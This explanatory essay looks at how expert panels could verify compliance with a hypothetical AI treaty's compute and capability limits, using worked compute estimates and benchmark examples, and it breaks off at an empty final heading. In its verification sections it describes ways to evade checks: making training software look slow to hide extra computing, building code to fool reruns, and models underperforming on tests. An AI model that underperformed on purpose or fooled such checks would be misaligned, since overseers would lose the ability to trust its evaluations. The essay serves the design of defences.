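# Settling technical disputes over compliance with an AI treaty: the role of expert bodies

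## What would experts be asked to decide, and why not leave it to the parties?

A treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to restricting how powerful AI models may become, or to supervising the most powerful ones jointly. No treaty with such limits appears to be in force as of December 2026, but researchers and campaigners have published many proposals. Most of these set limits that someone would have to measure, and states would eventually disagree about the measurements. In arms control and trade, governments have often sought help with such disputes from expert bodies such as scientific panels, inspectorates, laboratories and specialists who advise a court.

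Two hypothetical cases illustrate such disputes. State A has promised not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. A rival government tracks the electricity use of one of State A's data centres for three months and concludes that a training run there exceeded the limit. State A answers that the chips spent half of that time serving customers. State B has promised to report any model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. A former engineer at its leading AI company tells a foreign embassy that the company has such a model and did not report it. State B replies that the company's own tests found no such ability.

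### Limits on computing and limits on ability

State A's promise concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation such as one multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need more than 300 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, while ten thousand of those chips at full speed would need less than twelve days. Real training runs achieve only a share of full speed, called utilisation, which an outsider usually has to estimate.

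A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a treaty forbids a training run or requires the state to report it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made from 2023 onwards and found that most use one. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and so pose more risk. Compute is also a practical measure because it depends on physical chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and which outsiders can detect and count.

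The proposed limits differ by a factor of up to ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want the limit at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴ and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. Under Bilge's proposal, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop them above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Domestic lawmakers have generally set higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report above 10²⁶. The limit would also have to fall over time, since better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Miotti and Wasil would have the treaty's members review it at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggest every couple of months. A run that was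 lawful in spring might be over the limit by autumn, so experts examining State A would need to know when the run took place as well as how large it was.

State B's promise depends on a capability threshold, a described ability that triggers a treaty duty when a model has it. Testers look for the ability with capability evaluations, such as asking the model virology questions or having it attack a practice computer network. The results depend a good deal on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which changing a prompt can shift a score significantly. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

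The accusation against State A is therefore largely a dispute about whether a measurement is correct. The one against State B requires more judgment, since two competent people can run different tests and disagree in good faith.

### From evidence to response

Diplomats and researchers often use "verification" for everything between suspecting a violation and imposing a sanction. This covers at least four jobs, which require different people.

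| Step | State A (compute threshold) | State B (capability threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Gathering power readings, chip inventories and the data centre's logs | Getting access to the model, the company's test records and the engineer |
| Making a technical finding | Estimating the training compute of the run, with a margin of error | Establishing what the model can do, and under what elicitation |
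| Ruling on compliance | Deciding whether that amount of computing breaks the treaty | Deciding whether that ability is the one the treaty describes, and whether State B had to report it |
| Responding | Demanding a halt, imposing sanctions, leaving the treaty, or letting the matter go | The same choices, or a demand to lock the model away |

Collecting evidence mainly requires access. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article on what AI negotiators can learn from nuclear test-ban talks, describes compute as the easier case because data centres and their power sources are visible and an agreement could compel their operators to hand over logs. A technical finding, which is a conclusion about what happened or what somebody measured, requires scientific competence. A ruling requires authority to interpret the treaty. The response is a political decision, and states have seldom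 been willing to let others make it.

Experts' findings can be entirely correct without settling whether a state has complied. Suppose that a treaty forbids any "training run" above 10²⁵ FLOP but does not define the phrase. Experts get the complete logs from a developer in State A. They find that it used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and another 2 × 10²⁴ on post-training, the later work that improves its reasoning and teaches it to follow instructions. Both governments accept these figures. State A is 10 per cent over the limit if a training run includes both stages, but 10 per cent under if it includes only pre-training. Further measurement cannot resolve the dispute, because the two sides would still need to know what "training run" means in the treaty.

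Scholefield and colleagues note that specialists disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only pre-training, or also post-training and even the computing a model uses once it is in service. A careful drafter could settle the point in a sentence, but new training methods might well reopen it a few years later.

Capability thresholds have a deeper version of the same problem. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer hard biology questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Experts could report State B's test scores correctly without anyone knowing whether they amount to "substantial help". Righetti proposes working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers,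 such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's assistance. If a treaty named a test of that kind in advance, the experts' finding would largely determine the ruling, but the test would be slow, expensive and delicate to run.

Some designs deliberately have one body assess, rule and respond. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. This would save time, which matters if a dangerous model is already in training. But anyone who wanted to avoid a pause would have a reason to dispute the measurements behind it. A government that is willing to accept the network's measurements also might not let it order a pause.

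### Why the parties might keep the decision

The simplest arrangement has no experts in the middle at all. Each government watches the others, draws its own conclusions and acts on them.

There are good reasons to leave these decisions to the parties. The strongest evidence in a case like State A's may be a satellite image, an intercepted message or a human source, and a government that shares such material with an international body risks exposing how it was obtained. Without that material, the body might clear a state that the accuser knows is cheating. If experts wrongly find that State B has no dangerous model, State B's rivals may suffer far more than the experts, who lose some reputation. Governments also weigh questions that technical analysis can't settle, such as whether an overrun was deliberate, whether it is worth a crisis, and what else the two governments are negotiating at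 the time.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and that the most important decisions will be domestic. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, would have the two countries improve safety in parallel and keep talking. He thinks officials can learn a lot from such talks, because they can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

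### Why they might want someone else to make the finding

Neither side has much reason to believe the other. Sheehan acknowledges that if Chinese officials said they were testing for some danger, the Americans could not just take their word for it, and that leaders with no information will assume the other side is racing ahead recklessly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the same talks as vulnerable to concerns over intent, access and verification. Sheehan's dialogue may be enough while neither country has obligations to the other, but under a treaty with numerical limits, an impression of seriousness would not show whether State A had exceeded them.

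Both sides in State A's case have an interest in the answer. The accuser may want to slow a competitor or see inside its data centres, and the accused wants to prevent both. Each therefore discounts the other's evidence, even when it is true. This protects a guilty state, but it hurts an innocent one just as much. Even if State A had complied and published its logs in full, its rival could call them forgeries. An outside body with its own access to the site would give State A a way to show that it had complied. It would also help the treaty's other members, most of which would have no satellites or intelligence sources of their own and would otherwise have to take one side's word.

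Negotiators may narrow a treaty's scope if they lack verification methods that all parties accept. The 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty left out underground tests, which, according to War on the Rocks, were the category that needed intrusive verification.

These arguments mostly apply to different steps. The case for leaving decisions to the parties is strongest for the response and has some force for rulings. The case for using outsiders is strongest for the technical finding, because a government gives up little by letting someone else count operations and may gain a number that its rival cannot easily dismiss. Secret intelligence complicates this, because it belongs to the parties and the finding may depend on it.

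### Kinds of expert body

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) stresses that governing bodies need strong technical expertise of their own to track breakthroughs and anticipate risks. Governments can organise this expertise in several ways.

A standing scientific panel is a permanent group of scientists who review the state of knowledge and publish assessments. The United Nations now has one for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026 (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). A panel like this could advise on how fast better algorithms are making a compute threshold less effective. It would be poorly suited to finding out what happened in State A's data centre in March, which would require inspectors.

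A technical secretariat is the permanent staff of a treaty organisation, who collect data, inspect and report. They know what each state has declared, so they can notice an anomaly, which is an observation that does not fit the declaration and has not yet been explained. But the same office gathers and assesses the evidence, so a state that dislikes the result can attack both the evidence and the assessment at once.

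An ad hoc expert panel is set up for a single dispute, so its members can be chosen to suit the question, such as chip engineers in State A's case and biologists in State B's. But if the parties choose the members after the dispute has begun, each will scrutinize which side a candidate is likely to favor. Experts may also advise a tribunal (a court, a trade panel or a group of arbitrators), which uses their advice to understand the evidence but makes the ruling itself. A treaty could combine these bodies, for example by having a secretariat inspect, a panel make the finding and a tribunal interpret the text.

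### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

The United States and China, which build the most advanced AI systems, agreed to hold a governmental dialogue on AI after President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. They held the first session in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China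 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Their next meeting is due in Miami in mid-December. So far the two governments have announced no limit that an expert could check, either on computing or on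 AI ability.

China has also founded an organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reported that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia. The United States was not among them. Eight more states signed at the end of the month, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). For the state news agency Xinhua, 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, outlined the agreement's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. Their outline includes no expert body and no procedure for disputes. The organisation will give priority to helping developing countries build AI capacity, and membership is to place no "unnecessary" restrictions on any country's AI development, so it would be an unlikely place to bring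 a complaint against State A.

Researchers have gone further than governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors could check whether companies comply with limits on how they develop and deploy the most advanced models.

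In the most recent contribution, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues ask how governments could turn broad aims for AI into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three ways of checking them, through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They write that these mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

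## Can the computing used in a training run be counted closely enough?

Engineers have two standard ways to estimate how much training compute State A used. They can work out how many operations it took to train the model, based on the model itself, or how many operations the chips performed. The first method requires facts that only the developer has, but outsiders can sometimes attempt the second. Companies may use either method under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to count training compute for the EU's AI Act.

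### The two estimates

The estimate from the model is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

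A token counts each time the model trains on it. One model in the European Commission's worked examples went through its 61 billion tokens of data 164 times, so the token count in the formula is about 10 trillion. A developer that declared only the size of the dataset here would understate its computing by a factor of 164. Many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which only a fraction of the parameters are used for any one token. For these models, the formula uses the number of active parameters, not the total.

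The factor of six is an approximation. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculated the computing needed per token to train four models, two of them made by their own company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Compared with their figures, the formula is within 1 per cent for Meta's Llama 405B, 10 per cent too high for Alibaba's Qwen-72B, 11 per cent too low for DeepSeek-V3 and 19 per cent too low for DeepSeek-V2. The formula leaves out, among other things, the computing used to relate tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

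The estimate from the hardware is

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

with speed in FLOP/s and time in seconds. Manufacturers publish peak speeds, and an outsider may be able to learn roughly how many chips a site has and how long they ran. Utilisation is harder. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and how much they lose depends on the developer's software. The Commission's own examples simply assume 50 per cent.

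### A run close to the limit

Suppose State A has joined a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. State A declares a model with 20 billion active parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 4 per cent under the limit.

A rival government has learned that 4,096 chips ran at the site for ten days. Each has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about the same as Nvidia's H100 for 16-bit numbers. At full speed they would have performed 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The rival's analysts assume 40 per cent utilisation and estimate 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 40 per cent over the limit.

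The two governments could agree on the number of chips, their speed and the ten days, and still disagree about compliance. State A's declaration implies an average utilisation of 27.4 per cent, and the run crosses the limit at 28.5 per cent. The finding therefore depends on about one percentage point of a figure that the rival has guessed. State A can also offer innocent explanations for a low average. At 40 per cent utilisation, the declared run would have taken just under seven days, and the chips might have spent the other three serving customers, undergoing repair or running an attempt that failed.

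The European Commission lets developers use any method whose result they judge to be accurate within 30 per cent. That margin would not help here, because both estimates would have ranges that include the limit. State A's would run from 6.7 × 10²³ to 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the rival's would start at 9.8 × 10²³, just below the limit.

A wide margin of error does less harm in European law because exceeding the compute threshold is not an offence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission, and may then argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. A treaty that bans training runs above a limit outright would need either a smaller margin of error or a rule for estimates that straddle the limit. Better measurement cannot settle how likely a breach must be before anyone acts on it, because that is a question about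 the standard of proof.

### Records that would narrow the gap

State A's training logs would be the most direct evidence. A log normally shows how many tokens the model processed at each step and how long the step took. If the chips worked on the declared run for the full ten days, they processed about 9.3 million tokens a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would have processed 13.5 million. Experts could easily see that difference, but logs are text files that State A could edit, so they would want to compare the logs with other evidence.

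During training, developers periodically save copies of a model, called checkpoints. These would confirm how many parameters the model has and, together with its code, how many are active. A checkpoint is much weaker evidence of how many tokens the model was trained on. Power readings could help show when the chips were busy, since chips draw more electricity when they work harder. Seven busy days followed by three quiet ones would produce different readings from ten days of steady, inefficient work.

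Experts could also rerun part of the training. They would start from one checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data using chips they trust, and check whether they reached the next checkpoint. A match would be good evidence that State A trained the model as declared between those two checkpoints. The rerun would also show how efficiently the code runs, which the rival had to guess.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine these checks in what they call compute accounting. Trusted computers would confirm that the declared work can be reproduced, and sensors such as power meters would indicate how much computing the site did in total. The declared work should add up to that total. If a rerun showed that State A's code reaches 40 per cent utilisation, and the meters showed ten days of heavy use, about three days of computing would be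 missing from the declaration.

This procedure has not yet been tested. Baker and colleagues list two unsolved problems that bear directly on State A's case. The first is to work out the best utilisation a given piece of training software could reach on a given set of chips, and what its power use should look like. A cheating state would want its software to look slow, so that it could use the supposedly wasted computing for hidden training. The second is to detect code or data designed to fool a partial rerun.

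*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Five require reports on how owners use their computing, but only three include rerunning declared work.

Scher and colleagues would have experts collect most of the records before any dispute began. Under their draft, a state must report every run above 10²² FLOP in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total computing. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and the agreement's technical body can ask for checkpoints during it. These rules would easily cover State A's model. The technical body would also pass information about declared runs to the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, would protect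 this information more. Its proposed agency would keep the information to itself unless it found a violation, and would then give all members enough to judge for themselves. Under either draft, State A would hand over some of its developer's most valuable secrets, so its cooperation may depend on whether experts can check the records without exposing those secrets.

### Trying the method on a real model

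DeepSeek has published enough about one of its models for anyone to compare the two estimates. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China.

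The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times the correct figure, and would think the model had passed the European threshold of 10²⁵.

The hardware estimate uses the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which is about the same as the H100's. At that speed, 2.788 million GPU hours would give 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the two estimates match if utilisation was 33 per cent. The hours include some later training beyond the 14.8 trillion tokens. Excluding that training raises the required utilisation to 35 per cent, and also using Zhao and colleagues' higher figure for operations per token raises it to 39 per cent.

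An outsider who knew only the hours spent on the main stage of training would have estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by assuming 40 per cent, or 4.7 × 10²⁴ with the Commission's assumption of 50 per cent. These errors are large, but they would not have mattered under either threshold, because every estimate is at least three times the limit in the draft agreement and less than half the European one. The counting is good enough for this run and would be for most runs that are not close to a limit, but State A's run is so close that it is hard to judge.

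The match between the two estimates is only weak evidence that they are right. Utilisation here comes from dividing one estimate by the other, not from a published figure, so some value will always make them agree. The comparison can still rule out implausible figures. Utilisation of 110 per cent would have meant that the hours or the tokens were wrong, and 3 per cent would have suggested that the chips were mostly doing something else. A third is believable, but all the numbers come from DeepSeek, and a company that wanted to mislead could choose numbers that fit together.

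State A could do the same. Its 4,096 chips could have trained the declared model on 8 trillion tokens at 27.4 per cent utilisation, or on 11.7 trillion tokens at 40 per cent. Both accounts are consistent with the hardware, but only one describes a legal training run.

A match also does not show that the declared run was the only one. DeepSeek states that its total leaves out earlier research and test runs. A government could also train a model at another site, which could be small. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres with roughly 10,000 H100s or more but may miss smaller ones. State A's site has fewer than half that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that even 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years.

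### Disputes about what counts

Suppose experts obtain all of State A's records and find that the developer's first attempt failed after three days. The developer then started again from scratch and finished the declared model in the remaining seven. The site ran at 40 per cent utilisation throughout. Both governments were then right about the computing, because the model took 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP and the site performed about 1.4 × 10²⁴ in total. Whether State A broke the treaty depends on whether the failed attempt counts.

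Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings. The Commission instead counts computing by model. For the 10²⁵ threshold, developers should generally include all the computing that contributed to a model's abilities. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the computing that directly updates the parameters. The two texts treat the likely disputes differently, and in several places neither has a clear rule.

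| Question | European Commission (10²⁵ threshold) | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Every operation counts once | Actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher |
| Failed runs | Excluded if only people learned from them | A failed run is still a training run, but there is no rule on adding it to the next attempt |
| Synthetic data (training text written by AI) | Included, with discarded text, unless the data is public | No explicit rule |
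| Distillation (training on a stronger model's output) | The stronger model's own training is excluded | No explicit rule |
| Text written during reinforcement learning | No explicit rule, but probably included | Reinforcement learning is training, but there is no explicit rule on the writing |
| Merged models | The training of all the merged models is included | No explicit rule |
| Runs in stages | Added together | 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run, 10²³ for a post-training run |
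| Calculations repeated to save memory | Excluded | No explicit exception |

**Number format.** Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half an operation, developers could do twice as many within the same limit. The "whichever is higher" rule in Scher and colleagues' draft prevents this by counting an 8-bit operation in full, as Europe's rule does. The two rules differ for more precise formats. The draft would presumably count a 32-bit operation as more than one, but it gives no conversion rate.

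Outsiders need to know the number format under either rule, because it changes the peak speed in their estimate. If State A used 8-bit numbers, its run would cross the limit at a utilisation of only 14 per cent. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit, and its utilisation falls to about 17 per cent when measured against the chips' peak 8-bit speed.

Developers who are short of memory often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Repeating all of the model's processing of each token raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight, which would take State A's total from 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP to 1.28 × 10²⁴. The Commission tells developers to leave out the repeated operations. Scher and colleagues base their measure on "the number of mathematical operations done", which seems to include them. If so, State A's run would be 28 per cent over the limit by their measure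 and 4 per cent under it by the Commission's.

**Reinforcement learning and synthetic data.** In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Writing each token takes about two operations per parameter. If State A's model wrote more than a trillion tokens during this training, the writing alone would push the total past 10²⁴ FLOP.

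State A's lawyers could answer that writing does not optimise any parameters, so only the later adjustment is training. Its rival would reply that the two form a single process. The Commission has settled a similar question for synthetic data in its guidelines. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. The same logic would cover reinforcement learning, though the guidelines do not mention it. This stage is also harder to measure from the hardware. Zhao and colleagues explain that memory speed, rather than calculation, tends to limit a model that is writing one token at a time. An analyst who assumed the usual 40 per cent utilisation could therefore overstate the computing considerably.

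**Distillation and merging.** DeepSeek improved V3 by distilling the reasoning of another of its models, R1. The worry for a treaty is that a developer could use a powerful existing model to teach a new one, and the new model's computing count would not include the old one's training. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them free to download. The draft might address this because it restricts larger runs to techniques on an approved list, and its technical body could leave distillation off that list.

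Merging models raises a similar problem. A developer might train two models with 6 × 10²³ FLOP each and average their parameters. The Commission would count 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the merged model, but under the draft each training run is legal, and averaging takes almost no computing.

**Runs in stages.** State A could spend 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP on pre-training and 9 × 10²² on post-training. Each is below its own limit in the draft, but together they come to 1.05 × 10²⁴. The state could then do more post-training runs of the same size, because the draft's definitions do not specify whether to add successive runs together. It is also unclear which models the lower limit, the one for post-training, covers. The draft defines post-training as any training run after pre-training, but Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the limit is meant for models created before the agreement. A state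 that wanted to train a new model for longer would cite the commentary against a rival relying on the definition.

European law uses a relative limit for a related purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, that limit would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eleven times the draft's limit on post-training.

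### What experts could fix and what the parties would have to

Some of these problems are errors of measurement. Utilisation, the number of tokens, the number format and the amount of text a model wrote are facts, and experts with enough access could establish them to within a few per cent. If State A had run its chips at 27.4 per cent utilisation throughout, as its declaration implies, good logs and a rerun would probably be enough to clear it.

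The rule leaves open whether the failed attempt and the repeated calculations count, as it does for post-training. A panel that decided these questions would be writing part of the treaty while appearing to measure something, and the losing side could fairly object that it never agreed to that rule. Only the parties can settle them, preferably before anyone knows which party each answer would favour.

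The parties could write a formula into an annex. It might count six operations per active parameter for every token a model trains on and two for every token it generates, and ignore repeated calculations. The result would be somewhat inaccurate, as Zhao and colleagues' figures show, but predictably so for everyone, and experts would only have to check the inputs. The annex would still need rules for merged models and failed runs.

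It would also become outdated as training methods changed. The Commission considers a complete list of what to include unfeasible and warns that its exclusions may change too. It does not appear to have changed its counting rules in 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, which the Commission published in July 2025, but describes no new way of counting. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties of model developers only on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The guidelines are not binding, so if a company disputes how the Commission counts, the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the law means.

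An AI treaty might have no such court. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body proposes changes to the definitions, and the United States and China can each veto them. Its director-general may change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it. Even an approved definition would come too late for a run that had already finished. The draft's requirement to report runs in advance may be more useful. If State A had to explain beforehand how it would count failed attempts and repeated calculations, the inspectors could object while the developer could still make the run smaller.

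## Can experts show that a model has crossed a capability limit?

State B has promised to report any model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. This promise is harder to check than State A's limit on computing, because no log or power meter records such help. Experts would have to test the model and then infer from its score what a person could do with it outside the test, and State B could challenge both the test and the inference.

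A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to draw it out, for instance because they withheld tools that a real user would have. The test may also be unsuitable, such as one that covers textbook biology when the treaty is about laboratory work. A model may also do worse in tests than in ordinary use, whether or not its developer intended that. High scores can mislead too, because the answers may have been in the model's training data.

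*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, gives results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 per cent. Because the models might have read about those flaws, OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39 per cent on it and Sol 5.5 per cent. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since the newer tasks may also have been harder. But a panel that had seen only the original scores would have thought the two models much closer in capability than they were.

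Some tests are too easy to measure the best models. According to an article republished by the Chinese website 53AI, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks lasting "at least" 16 hours, which was near the top of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. If a treaty set its limit at 40 hours, that test could not show which side of the limit the model was on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, an overview of verification methods, judges that as of 2026 AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' means of testing them.

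### What a panel would have to check

The panel would first check that it had the right model, since State B could hand over an older version or one that its developer had weakened for the test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the test in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from each of them. They say this hardware could confirm that the model under test is identical to the one State B trained or deployed, but warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

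Honest testers can also measure something other than the model they name. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of medical questions, it used another Anthropic model, Opus 5, wherever the service refused to answer. The 58.1 per cent score that OpenAI published for Fable 5.1 therefore reflects some answers from Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed this in a footnote, but a diplomat reading the table could easily miss it.

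The kind of access experts get matters for a similar reason. The version of Astra that OpenAI released refuses to write attacks on software, so the company ran its main cybersecurity tests without the production safeguards. If State B let experts use only its public service, they might get mostly refusals and learn very little about what the underlying model can do. State B's own officials could presumably switch the safeguards off, and so could anyone who stole the model.

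The panel would also need the test questions and an assurance that State B had not seen them in advance. It would need to know how many attempts the model had and who marked them. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. Either figure could be the right one for a treaty, depending on whether a failed attempt would have consequences for an attacker. The marking can also be disputed. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the medical answers of Anthropic's models, and State B would be unlikely to accept a grader made by its rival.

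Scores are often hard to interpret without a human comparison. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its makers tested about 500 members of the public to set a baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The median excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is probably more demanding than an average player's performance.

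In State B's case, the result could depend on which people are chosen. A model that teaches a trained virologist nothing might help a novice a great deal. The treaty's phrase "substantially help" does not specify whom the model would be helping, or whether to compare that person with someone who has a search engine, a textbook or last year's AI model. Even if everyone accepted the score, passing a test does not prove a model dangerous, as Righetti points out.

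### How much the setup can change a score

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how strongly results can depend on a model's tools and memory. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 per cent in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

ARC Prize has published more detail about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

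| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a treaty covered any model that scored above 80 per cent, Astra would be below the limit at every level of reasoning effort in the standard setup and above it at every level in the adapted one. More effort did not reliably raise the score. In the standard setup, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Higher spending does not explain the adapted setup's better results, since its best run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run cost about $26,000.

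ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard setup allows a fair comparison between developers, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The adapted result would be more useful for a treaty concerned with danger, because someone who wanted to misuse a model would not restrict it to the standard setup.

An outsider would not need the developer's help to get a higher score from a model. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, tested Anthropic's Opus 5 with its own setup. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score with the model's official 30.16 per cent. The company was advertising its product, and the comparison is sound only if both runs used the same games, some of which ARC Prize keeps private. But if the result holds, outsiders more than tripled the score without changing the model.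 It would also mean that much of the gap in OpenAI's launch table, which listed Astra at 99.9 per cent and Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent, came from the setup.

State B's lawyers might object, with some justification, that such a result measures the tools and not the model. In another experiment, Astra could write and run its own code, and ARC Prize says those results reflect the model and its tools together. The treaty would have to state which tools count. A sensible list would include whatever a determined user could buy or build within a fixed budget, and experts would need to update it fairly often.

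### Showing an ability and failing to rule it out

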